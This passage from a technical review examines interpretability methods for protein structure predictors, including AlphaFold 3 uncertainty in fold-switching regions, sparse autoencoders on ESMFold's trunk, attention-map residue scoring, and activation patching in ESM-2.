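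AlphaFold 3 was less certain about the switching regions. Their distance probabilities were more spread out, with an average entropy of 2.25 compared with 1.39 elsewhere in the same proteins, and their confidence scores were slightly lower. This uncertainty could help locate a region that may switch, but it wouldn't identify the residues that determine which fold AlphaFold 3 predicts. Removing the alignment made the two predictions differ more, but only because both got worse.

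### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, corresponds to something recognisable, such as a buried strand. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries on five blocks of ESMFold's folding trunk.

They tested how well a linear classifier could distinguish contacts from other residue pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the residue vectors from ESM-2's last layer, the classifier scored 0.636, and adding the trunk's features raised the score to 0.954. They conclude that the trunk computes relations between residues that the language model leaves out.

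The gain probably overstates what the trunk adds. The classifier could combine two residue vectors only by placing them side by side and multiplying matching entries. An attention head first transforms the vectors with its own matrices, so it can compare any entry of one with any entry of the other. This may be why ESM-2's best heads identify many contacts that are hard to read from its residue vectors. The trunk also transforms the vectors before multiplying them, so it could extract some of the information that ESM-2 had already computed.

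Other researchers are applying these methods to newer predictors. *PairSAE* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on Boltz-2's pair representation, and *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports interventions that change the secondary structure in Boltz-1's predictions.

### Scoring residues from each kind of map

Row maps are the obvious source of a residue score for AlphaFold2 because they connect residues, but a score from first-row maps could miss most of what reaches the structure, even for a protein whose prediction depends on row attention. For most proteins in Hayes and Krishnan's test, the prediction hardly depended on the final vectors of the protein's own sequence, and that sequence supplies only a small part of the outer product mean. Column attention can also carry its information to other sequences, which a row map wouldn't show.

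Column attention matters more to the prediction, but its weights rank related sequences, not residues. A researcher could add up how much each position draws from those sequences, but the total wouldn't show whether the predicted structure depends on that position.

Each weight in a triangle attention map involves three residues, so scoring individual residues from these maps requires a rule for dividing the weight among them, and any such rule would be somewhat arbitrary. Skipping triangle attention also changed the predictions for most proteins so little that the choice of rule would hardly matter.

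Late sequence-attention maps in ESMFold's trunk are better suited to showing which contacts the network has already computed than which residues it relies on. They could help a researcher find the block where a predicted contact appears, but a residue with many high attention weights may simply have many neighbours.

Maps from ESM-2 are harder to judge. Lu and colleagues found that patching ESM-2's internal vectors rarely produced a hairpin, but this may reflect how they applied the patches rather than a lack of relevant computation in ESM-2. Patching the residue vectors at the start of the trunk often worked, and according to Liu and colleagues, ESM-2's last layer has a weight of 0.90 in the mixture of layers that the trunk receives. Patching that layer should therefore have had a similar effect.

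Patching could also measure reliance without an attention map. A researcher could run ESMFold once with the full sequence and once with residue 95 masked, then copy only that residue's vector from the masked run into the full run at block 0. The change in a predicted distance would show how much the trunk relies on that vector. But the vector already contains information from other residues, so measuring reliance on the amino acid itself would still require masking residue 95 in the input and rerunning the whole network.
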